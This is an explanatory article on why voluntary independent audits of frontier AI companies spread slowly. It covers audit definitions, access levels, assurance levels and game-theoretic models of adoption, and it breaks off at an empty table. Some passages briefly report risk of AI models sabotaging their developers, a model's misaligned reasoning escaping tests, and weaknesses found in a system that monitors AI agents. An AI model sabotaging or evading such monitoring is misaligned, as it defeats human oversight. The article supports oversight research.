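# Why voluntary AI safety practices such as independent audits spread slowly

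## What independent AI audits are and who takes part in them

In an independent audit of an AI company, outsiders with access to the company's non-public information check its safety claims and practices against a standard. Accountants do much the same for company finances, and testing laboratories do so for electrical goods. AI audits mainly concern frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are among the most capable available. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test their own models and publish descriptions of the results in system cards. Readers usually cannot tell from a system card how good the tests were or whether the company left out an awkward result.

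Much of the vocabulary is recent and comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or want more audits, so the paper is advocacy as well as description. Even so, its definitions are the clearest available.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

In that vocabulary, an evaluation is any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. A verification is a check on whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to give other people grounds for relying on what the organisation has told them.

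In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument rested partly on the claim that one model, Claude Opus 4, was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do unaided, had already estimated how long a software task the Claude models could manage. METR's work was an evaluation, since it measured the models but did not give a verdict on Anthropic.

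Anthropic also said it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR asked for the calculation behind the company's estimate of the increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) between the two models. Checking that estimate is verification. METR also did verification when it compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that the public version marked every place where Anthropic had removed text.

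METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the argument as a whole and comes closest to an audit. The reviewers read the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier tests. They sent written questions, interviewed key employees, and had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions its case rested on. They also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. They agreed that the risk was very low, but they thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the company's tests making it obvious. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then changed its report to address many of the objections, and the final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

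Even this was a light form of audit, since METR criticised Anthropic's case rather than building its own. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude as audits. It explained that these were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

### Access, and what an auditor can conclude from it

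Access means what the outsider can see and do. With black-box access, a tester sends requests to a model and reads the answers, as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some inside information, such as the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the architecture and the training data. Access can also include material beyond the model itself, such as records of training runs, accounts of how the company used its computers, incident reports, minutes of meetings, and conversations with staff.

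The auditor's possible conclusions depend on which of these the company opens up. Suppose a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen. An outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer, and the difference matters if the filter might fail. For that reason, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used a version with the guardrails off as well as the final one, and could read the model's raw reasoning. Testing a model can't show whether managers followed their own release rules when a deadline was close, so an auditor checking that needs access to the decision records and the people who made the decisions.

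An auditor can be right about what they examined but wrong about the company as a whole, a danger Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may run a well-behaved public product alongside an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. It may also protect its customer-facing service well but its stored model weights poorly, so a thief could run the stolen model without the public service's safeguards. A small change of settings after the auditor leaves can also make a correct finding out of date.

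Time and the right to publish are part of access too. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with an OpenAI model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more business days are often necessary. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it appeared. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, are outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

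### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in the result. They also gave rough cost estimates, "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What could still escape notice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
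| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, computing records, safety decisions, staff across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
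| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by separate teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In practice, the levels differ in what an auditor could vouch for. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might state that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could state that the team had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At both levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume that the company is not trying to deceive. Only the top level is meant for companies or countries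 that would cheat if they could.

The paper called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. Most outside testers at that point had no more access than an ordinary user. The paper also conceded that some other professions would not accept AAL-1 work as an audit. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if someone invested in common methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. Its guess for AAL-3 was early 2027 at the soonest, and for AAL-4 late 2027.

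### The parties

Developers hold most of the power because they decide which auditors get access. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), has described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise "where appropriate", alongside the companies' internal testing.

The best-known evaluators are small and mostly non-profit. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and noted that nobody had settled who should pay for their work. METR relies largely on donors. In August 2026, its *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

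Commercial firms also take part. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a partnership between the US government's AI institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR pointed out that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

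Governments run their own testing institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By agreement with developers, both have tested models before release. Both belong to a ten-member network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which also includes Kenya and the European Union.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, to make audits of frontier developers "effective and universal". AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists its donors, who include a company that insures AI risks and some current and former employees of frontier developers. No single donor provides most of the money.

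Others might use an audit's results without taking part in it. A hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy and an investor considering a stake all need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist, and few of them could find out alone. They won't necessarily reward a company for being audited, though, and most proposals to make them do so through purchasing rules and insurance terms have not yet been put into practice.

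### What an audit costs a company and what it may gain

The fee is probably the smallest burden of an audit, since a few hundred thousand dollars means little to companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations. Staff time is scarcer, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones preparing the next model. METR's 2025 review took several rounds of revision on both sides.

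Delay is harder for companies to manage. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A company that allowed 20 business days would have to delay releasing a finished model or stop changing it earlier. An AAL-2 audit would take even longer.

Leaks are another risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers worry embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Yet to judge a risk, an auditor may need information that the company considers a trade secret. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

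Finally, an audit may find problems that the company then has to explain to its customers, a risk it can avoid by never inviting auditors in. In October 2026 METR announced that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could fix them, but the announcement had made their discovery public.

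An auditor who finds a fault early may prevent an accident. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They expect an audited company to win the trust of cautious business customers more easily, do better in competitive tenders, and have evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. Insurers might also offer better terms. Apart from the early fixes, these benefits depend on how others respond to the audit, while the company bears the costs regardless. Competitors also share some of the benefit, because a serious accident at one developer could damage confidence in all of them.

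### What "voluntary" and "slow" mean

Voluntary here means that no law requires the audit. NPR found no legal mandate for outside evaluation of frontier models in autumn 2026, and described the European Union's AI Act as recommending it to large developers without requiring it. However, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. Six companies signed a promise at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but no law backs that promise either. A developer can therefore choose whether to have an audit, who conducts it, how much the auditor sees and when the work starts, and it often has a say in what the auditor publishes.

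Brundage made a rough comparison of technologies, using scores from AI systems and warning readers not to trust the details. He concluded that outside scrutiny usually either increases sharply after an accident that kills many people or grows slowly over decades. By that standard, scrutiny of AI has grown fast, from approximately nothing a decade ago to something today. But unlike aircraft and medicines, AI systems can change every few weeks. A frontier model can fall behind the frontier within a year, and an audit finding can be out of date within days of a software update.

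It therefore makes more sense to measure the spread of audits against the progress of the models than against the calendar. The useful measures are how many frontier developers accept an outside check, how deep it goes, and whether it comes early enough to affect a release. As a rough guide, a leading developer that has not had an AAL-2 audit by the end of 2026 is behind what Brundage and colleagues thought feasible in their January 2026 timetable, although that timetable assumed investment that may not have come.

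## Why each company waits for the others: models of adoption thresholds

An audit may be worth more to a company once its rivals have had one. If so, each company has a reason to let another go first, even if all of them would like to end up audited. Sociologists and economists studied this kind of waiting decades before frontier AI models existed. Since 2019, a few researchers have applied similar mathematics to AI developers.

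### How one cautious firm can stop a cascade

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes choices between two options when the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. Its main example is joining a riot. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does, which is the point where the benefits to that person begin to exceed the costs. A firm's threshold for audits is the number of other firms that must be audited before it will be.

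Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The firm with a threshold of 0 has an audit whatever the others do. That is enough for the firm with a threshold of 1, those two audits are enough for the firm with a threshold of 2, and so on until all six firms have had audits. If the second firm were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.7. But adoption would stop at one firm, because every other firm would be waiting for at least two audits.

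Granovetter's own version had 100 people in a square, and the same small change cut the number of rioters from 100 to one. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Someone who saw that only one company out of six had been audited might decide that the other five had no interest in audits, even though most of them were close to following. In the stalled example, persuading any one of the five would bring the count to two, and the remaining four would then follow without being persuaded.

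Let F(x) be the share of firms whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has adopted now, a share F(r) will have adopted one step later, and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, very few people riot. As the thresholds spread out, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, even though the average is still 25.

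Two of his refinements matter for audits. First, he let a friend's behaviour weigh twice as much as a stranger's, and an AI developer probably also gives extra weight to what its closest competitor does. Second, adoption has to be visible to influence others. If companies keep their audits secret, their rivals may not know that their own thresholds have been passed, and so they do nothing.

### Two games that look alike from outside

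A threshold shows when a firm will act but not how much it gains or loses. To illustrate the payoffs, suppose an audit costs 10 and an audited firm gains 4 for each other firm that has also been audited. Audits might work like this for several reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that safety practices are hard to compare across companies without shared assessment, so a customer has little to compare a lone audit with. Auditors who work with several companies can also pass on good methods. And a delay of a few weeks hurts a firm less if its competitors accept it too.

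An audited firm gets 4k − 10 when k other firms have been audited. It loses 10 if it is alone, loses 2 if two others have been audited, and gains 2 if three have, so every firm has a threshold of 3. Having no firms audited is stable, because the first firm to move would lose 10. Having all of them audited is also stable, because a firm that dropped out would give up a gain of 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling reached the general result in the 1970s that the same preferences can support more than one stable outcome.

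Once three of the six firms adopt, the other three will follow. If adoption stopped at three, each adopter would lose 2, but a fourth firm would gain 2 by joining them, and the last two would gain more. When all six have adopted, each is better off by 10, including the first three.

The model becomes a prisoner's dilemma if we change one assumption and let each audit benefit every other firm, audited or not. This might happen because an audit makes a serious accident less likely and so protects confidence in the whole industry. An unaudited firm then gains 4k without paying anything.

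| Other firms audited | Payoff with an audit (both games) | Payoff without one: assurance game | Payoff without one: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by 10 in every row if it stays unaudited. All six firms would still prefer universal audits, which are worth 10 to each, to none. In both games, therefore, it is possible that no firm gets audited even though every firm would like the whole industry to be audited.

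The remedies differ, though. In the assurance game, firms mainly need confidence that their rivals will also have audits. If a firm thinks each of its five rivals will have an audit with probability p, its expected payoff from having one is 20p − 10, so it goes ahead once p is above one half. Subsidising three pilot audits could create that confidence, and so could pledges that bind a company only if its rivals sign too. The subsidy can end once the other firms have joined.

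In the prisoner's dilemma, three subsidised pilot audits would give each of the other firms a benefit of 12 without their being audited, and the three firms would stop when the subsidy ended. An unenforced promise to get audited would also fail, because each firm gains 10 by breaking it. Adoption requires a lasting change in the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 10 for going without an audit, or customers who reliably pay an audited firm more than 10 extra.

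### Why firms that think ahead may still wait

In the threshold model, each firm considers how many audits already exist, but not whether its own audit would lead others to follow. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that the benefits of sharing a standard can't trap an industry in an inferior one if firms have identical preferences and complete information. With incomplete information, an industry can keep its existing standard even though a better one is available, which they called excess inertia.

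The assurance game above helps show why information matters so much. Suppose the six firms decide in public, one after another, with one turn each, and all know the payoffs. The sixth firm will have an audit if it sees that three others have had one. The fifth needs to see only two, because its own audit will make three and bring in the sixth. By the same reasoning, the fourth needs to see one and the third needs to see none. The first firm can work this out, so it has an audit and the rest follow.

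Suppose the first firm isn't sure that its rivals value audits as it does. If it stands to gain 10 when everyone follows and lose 10 when nobody does, it will go first only if it thinks the chance that they will follow is better than even. All six firms could favour audits and still each put that chance below half. Farrell and Saloner also considered how far communication can overcome this problem. Communication helps more in an assurance game, where a company has little reason to lie about its willingness to join, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would like its rivals to believe that it will have an audit, whether or not it means to.

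Going early can also cost more. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied industries that have to move to a new standard gradually, and found that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. The first companies to let auditors in must work out how to show them internal records without leaking secrets, and their staff have to teach auditors who are new to the job. Later companies can copy the arrangements. The same problem could return at each new depth of audit. If most developers settled on the limited AAL-1 audit, the first to try AAL-2 would again have to work out new arrangements and teach the auditors.

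### Waiting to learn what an audit is like

A company may wait to find out whether audits are worth having, even if its rivals' audits don't change the value of its own. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models this motive on its own. Some firms privately notice an opportunity that looks profitable, and each firm that notices one is a sign that conditions are good. Other firms learn that a firm has noticed one only when it invests, so each would like to watch the others before investing.

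In an invented example with two companies, audits cost 60 each and are equally likely to be worth 100 to both companies or nothing to either. Each company has private evidence about which is true, and that evidence is right 70% of the time. A company with favourable evidence expects to gain 10 from an audit now (70 − 60). If it waits and sees the other company go ahead, its confidence that audits are worthwhile rises to about 84% and its expected gain to about 24. If it learns instead that the other company's evidence was unfavourable, it skips the audit because it would now expect a loss. When the other company is sure to act on its evidence, waiting is worth about 14, or 13 if a round's delay reduces any gain by a tenth, and both figures are higher than the 10 expected from an audit now.

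But both companies can reason this way, and if both wait, neither learns anything. In equilibrium, a company with favourable evidence chooses at random, going ahead at once about 78% of the time. Its expected gain is then exactly 10, the same as if neither company could see the other. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* shows more generally that delay cancels everything firms could have gained by learning from one another. If both companies have favourable evidence but happen to wait, each takes the other's inaction as bad news, and neither ever has an audit.

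Chamley and Gale found that in large markets, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. When firms lose little by waiting, they almost never make an unprofitable investment, but they may all pass up a good one. Beyond a certain size, a larger industry doesn't start investing any faster, because the extra firms only add to the number that delay.

The remedy here is to publish what the early audits were like, including how long they took, whether anything leaked and whether any customer cared. A deadline could also help. In the two-company example, if waiting reduced the gain by 30% instead of 10%, both companies would act on favourable evidence immediately.

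### Models built for AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, brought this reasoning to AI companies. All three were then at OpenAI. They argued that companies racing to be first may each spend less on safety than all of them would like. In their set-up, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. With p as its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate, it does so when

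p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A company's payoff is a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of a cooperating rival, and d if neither cooperates. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust (p), a, or b rises, and as c or d falls.

If a is 10, b is −10 and the other two are zero, the company needs p to be above one half. Halving the loss from going alone lowers that threshold to one third, so sharing a pioneer's costs can do as much as building trust. But if c is 20, no value of p is high enough, and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. A government unsure which game it faces could therefore choose a remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, though it might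 impose more than necessary.

Repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Over many rounds, a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is very rapid, the race may be closer to a game that companies play only once, a concern that seems more pressing now than in 2019. They also acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that companies either cooperate or don't, choose deliberately, and understand perfectly what the others are doing, although much of the reason for having audits is that companies lack this understanding.

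*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race between two developers, who work through W steps towards a large prize B. A careful developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. A developer that skips safety procedures moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. The researchers then simulated 100 such players, who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

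When the prize is near and large, two careful developers can each expect B/2W per step. Two careless ones reach the prize s times sooner but lose it with probability r, so each expects (1 − r)sB/2W. Caution is therefore better for the pair when r is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, so caution spreads by imitation only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those limits are 0.33 and 0.78. In the range between them, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, developers would be better off if all were careful but drift into carelessness. Below 0.33, forcing developers to be careful would make them worse off as a group.

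Under these payoffs, the dilemma zone contains both games described earlier. Ignoring the small sums earned along the way, a developer facing a careful rival does best to be careful too once r passes 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and an assurance game from 0.67 to 0.78, where imitation leads developers away from being careful. So the level of risk alone can determine which game companies are in, and nobody knows that level for frontier AI.

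A smaller speed advantage does not remove the problem. If an audit stretched a 100-day release cycle to 120 days, s would be 1.2 and the dilemma zone would run from 0.17 to 0.72. The zone is this wide largely because a company with even a slight lead wins everything in this model. Real AI companies that come second still sell a great deal, so the model probably overstates the temptation to skip audits.

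*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, in which developers can promise to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both developers make it. If one then breaks it, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that never promised can take risks without penalty.

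At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful strategy was to promise to be careful, keep the promise if the rival also made one, punish a rival that broke its promise, and take risks when there was no agreement. At low risk most players declined to promise, and at high risk most were careful even without a promise. The promises therefore reduced only harmful carelessness. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some players began to make promises and then break them.

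This result is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but it depends on whether players can find out who has cheated and whether someone can slow the cheater down. AI companies have no obvious way to slow a competitor, though Han and colleagues suggest damage to its public reputation as one substitute. Outsiders would first need a way to detect broken promises, and an audit is one of the few available. The main model also has only two players, though Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more.

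Bad audits might not deter anyone. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023; published version Bova et al., 2024) extends the race model to include auditors. The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. A government requires every company to use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor catches unsafe behaviour 60% of the time in the main runs and makes a loss of 1 unless the government pays it. A bad auditor catches nothing and breaks even. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

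Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work, because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor. The auditor then finds nothing, earns no bounty and stops investing in its tools, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. It works better to pay every auditor a fee and take it back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour that later comes to light. The fee, which was 1.2 in the main runs, has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. Good auditors then become common in the dilemma zone, though some bad ones survive.

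Audits are compulsory in this model, so it can't explain why companies put off voluntary ones. But it shows that all companies could adopt audits and gain little safety from them. In the model, the benefit of paying auditors is also smaller with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are even fewer companies at the actual frontier.

Models from 2025 and 2026 focus more on the public's role. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated self-interested AI creators and users, with press coverage that could damage a creator's reputation. Coverage could lead creators to make safe products, but not if it was too unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe cost too much.

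*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users who choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that checks its own actions for harm before it acts. The second agent audits itself, and nobody in the model buys an outside audit. Under certain assumptions about how users respond to one another's experience, the model has a tipping point. If the share of users with the self-checking agent is below a critical level, the community drifts back to the approval-seeking agent, while above that level the self-checking agent almost always takes over. The community can't go back after that, even if the checks reflect the wrong values. An audit standard that won by reaching its tipping point first might be similarly hard to replace with a better one.

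### Which game the companies are playing

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes too far in saying that writing on AI safety lacked a formal analysis of why coordination fails, given the race models. But none of the models above represents a frontier developer freely deciding whether to buy an audit, and none uses measured payoffs. Han and colleagues turned to theory in 2019 partly because data on the AI race were hard to get.

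Researchers often decide which game the companies are playing when they assign the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which two AI companies each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them. A company does best if it loosens while its rival enforces, and worst if it enforces while its rival loosens. Loosening is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If business customers could see which company had loosened its safeguards, and left it, the choice might become an assurance game, or there might be no dilemma at all. Neither version is based on evidence about what such customers do.

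Companies' thresholds are also hard to infer from their behaviour. Granovetter suggested reading a person's threshold from the number of others who had adopted before them, but admitted that this explains little by itself. People may also be reacting to something other than one another, as when many put up umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. The six companies that signed the White House promise on outside auditors in September 2026 may likewise have been responding to the government. David Dozier tested threshold models on family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 villages to predict adoption in the other five. The predictions beat standard methods only when background facts about the women explained more than about half of the variation in their thresholds. A similar test would be hard to run on frontier AI, which is a single industry with only a handful of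 firms.

Those firms may differ in how much they want an audit. A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals might want one even if no rival had one, while a developer that gives its models away might never find one worth the trouble. A company might also want an audit only while audits are rare and help it stand out. Granovetter's basic model can't represent a person who joins when a few others have and leaves when too many do. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan ahead more, and copy their peers less, than their model assumes.

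Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by fixing the payoffs in advance. For real companies, the most useful evidence would be what happens after one of them has a thorough, visible audit. In an assurance game, rivals should become more willing to follow as more companies are audited, and the first companies should keep having audits after any outside funding ends. If rivals are waiting to learn, they should respond more to news about the audit's cost and whether it won customers than to the number of audits. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals would welcome the audit but change nothing themselves, and the audited company would be tempted to make its next audit less thorough.

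## Why auditors without a track record struggle to win clients: models of disclosure and reputation

Much of the benefit of an audit, which the models of waiting treated as fixed, depends on whether customers, insurers and investors believe the auditor, and on what they assume about unaudited companies. Economists developed theories of both for ordinary goods, bonds and company accounts, and these theories apply to AI with some adjustment.

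### Why good companies might be expected to volunteer

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked how much a seller will reveal if it can stay silent but cannot lie. His example is a seller of closed boxes that may hold up to 100 apples. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If the box has no label, they can conclude that it is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to print the exact number.

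Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom noted that this requires communication to cost nothing and the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something.

Suppose five AI developers have safety practices worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 to a customer, and audits are free and perfectly reliable. With no audits, the customer values each developer at the average, 50, so the developers at 90 and 70 gain by getting audited. The other three now average 30, so the developer at 50 gets audited too. The last two average 20, so the developer at 30 does the same. Only the worst developer remains unaudited, and the customer can infer from the missing audit that it is the worst. Economists call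 this unravelling.

If the unraveling result held for AI, voluntary audits would spread without pledges, subsidies or laws. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. Frontier AI probably violates several, and three of these violations are easy to quantify.

### Where unravelling stops

Audits cost money, take up staff time and cause delays. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, sellers whose quality is relatively low don't disclose it. Suppose that developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that an audit costs 10 on the same scale. A developer of quality *t* nets *t* − 10 with an audit. If everyone below *t* goes unaudited, customers value an unaudited developer at the group's average, *t*/2. These values are equal when *t* is 20, so the bottom fifth go unaudited. If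 an audit costs 25, the bottom half do, and at 50 everyone does.

According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it harms a firm more. A more thorough audit could therefore attract more companies or fewer, depending on whether its precision grows faster than its cost.

Customers may also fail to notice that a company has no audit. Suppose half of them value any silent developer at 50, while the other half draw the correct conclusion from its silence. The bottom third of developers then stay silent even if audits are free, and nearly half do if an audit costs 10.

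Dranove and Jin describe a real case of this. Before a US labelling law took effect, many makers of higher-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. When the law forced them to print it, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so shoppers can't have been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles. People choosing a chatbot are probably no more suspicious. A bank's purchasing department might be, which is one reason to expect audits to matter sooner for business customers.

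The third failure arises when a company might not know its own quality. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that they could release without harming their business. One of his explanations is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager who withholds bad news looks the same as one who has no news.

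If half of all developers have no evidence about their own safety, customers in the example above value a silent developer at about 41. A developer with evidence that its quality is below 41 therefore does better to stay silent. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, find the same behaviour when tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller reveals good results and withholds bad ones, which buyers cannot tell apart from inconclusive ones.

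This failure is especially likely in frontier AI, because nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to sabotage the way a food manufacturer measures fat. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower limit on what the system could do. A developer can therefore say, often honestly, that it doesn't know how safe its model is. A duty to publish results could even discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

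They mention other obstacles too. A company that scores well today may fear having to publish a worse score later. This could deter frontier AI developers in particular, because they release new models every few months. Cigarette makers all had a reason to stay silent, because even a company advertising a less harmful brand would have reminded customers that all cigarettes are harmful. An AI developer that publicised a thorough audit of its sabotage risk might similarly alarm customers who had never considered that risk.

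### What a pass is worth

The audits in the models so far are perfectly reliable. Real auditors make mistakes, and customers often can't tell how many. Here, an unsound company is one with a serious safety problem that the audit is meant to find. Suppose customers are initially 70% confident that a company is sound, and that a sound company passes an audit 95% of the time. How much a pass should raise their confidence then depends on how often the auditor passes unsound companies.

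If 700 of 1,000 companies are sound, an auditor that passes 95% of sound companies will pass 665 of them. If it also passes 80% of the 300 unsound companies, or 240, a customer who hears that a company passed should be 665/905, or about 73%, confident that it is sound, up from 70% without the audit. If the auditor passes only 20% of the unsound companies, or 60, that confidence rises to 665/725, or about 92%.

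| Auditor | Share of unsound companies passed | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be lenient | 80% | 73% | 37% |
| Known to be strict | 20% | 92% | 13% |
| Unknown, equally likely to be either | 50% on average | 82% | 19% |

The bottom row shows the new auditor's problem. It may be as strict as its established competitor, but a pass from it raises customers' confidence less because they have to allow for the chance that it isn't. A company that knows it is sound can expect a published audit by the known strict auditor to raise customers' confidence from 70% to 88% on average, allowing for the occasional unfair fail. With the unknown auditor it can expect 78%, which is less than half the gain, even if the audit is done equally well.

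A company that doesn't know whether it is sound fares even worse. However good the auditor, customers' confidence after a published audit averages 70% across passes and fails, the same as before the audit. Such a company gains only if the audit reveals a problem it can fix, if it can hide a bad result, or if some customers will buy only above a certain level of confidence.

### How slowly a record builds

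An auditor would naturally try to prove that it is strict by pointing to the unsound companies it has caught. But a new auditor that has examined ten unsound companies and caught them all may still have been lucky. An auditor that misses 26% of unsound companies would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% threshold, the record therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26%. The right-hand column below shows how confident a cautious customer would be that a company is sound after it passes, if the customer assumes the highest miss rate the record allows.

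| Unsound companies examined, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Cautious customer's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
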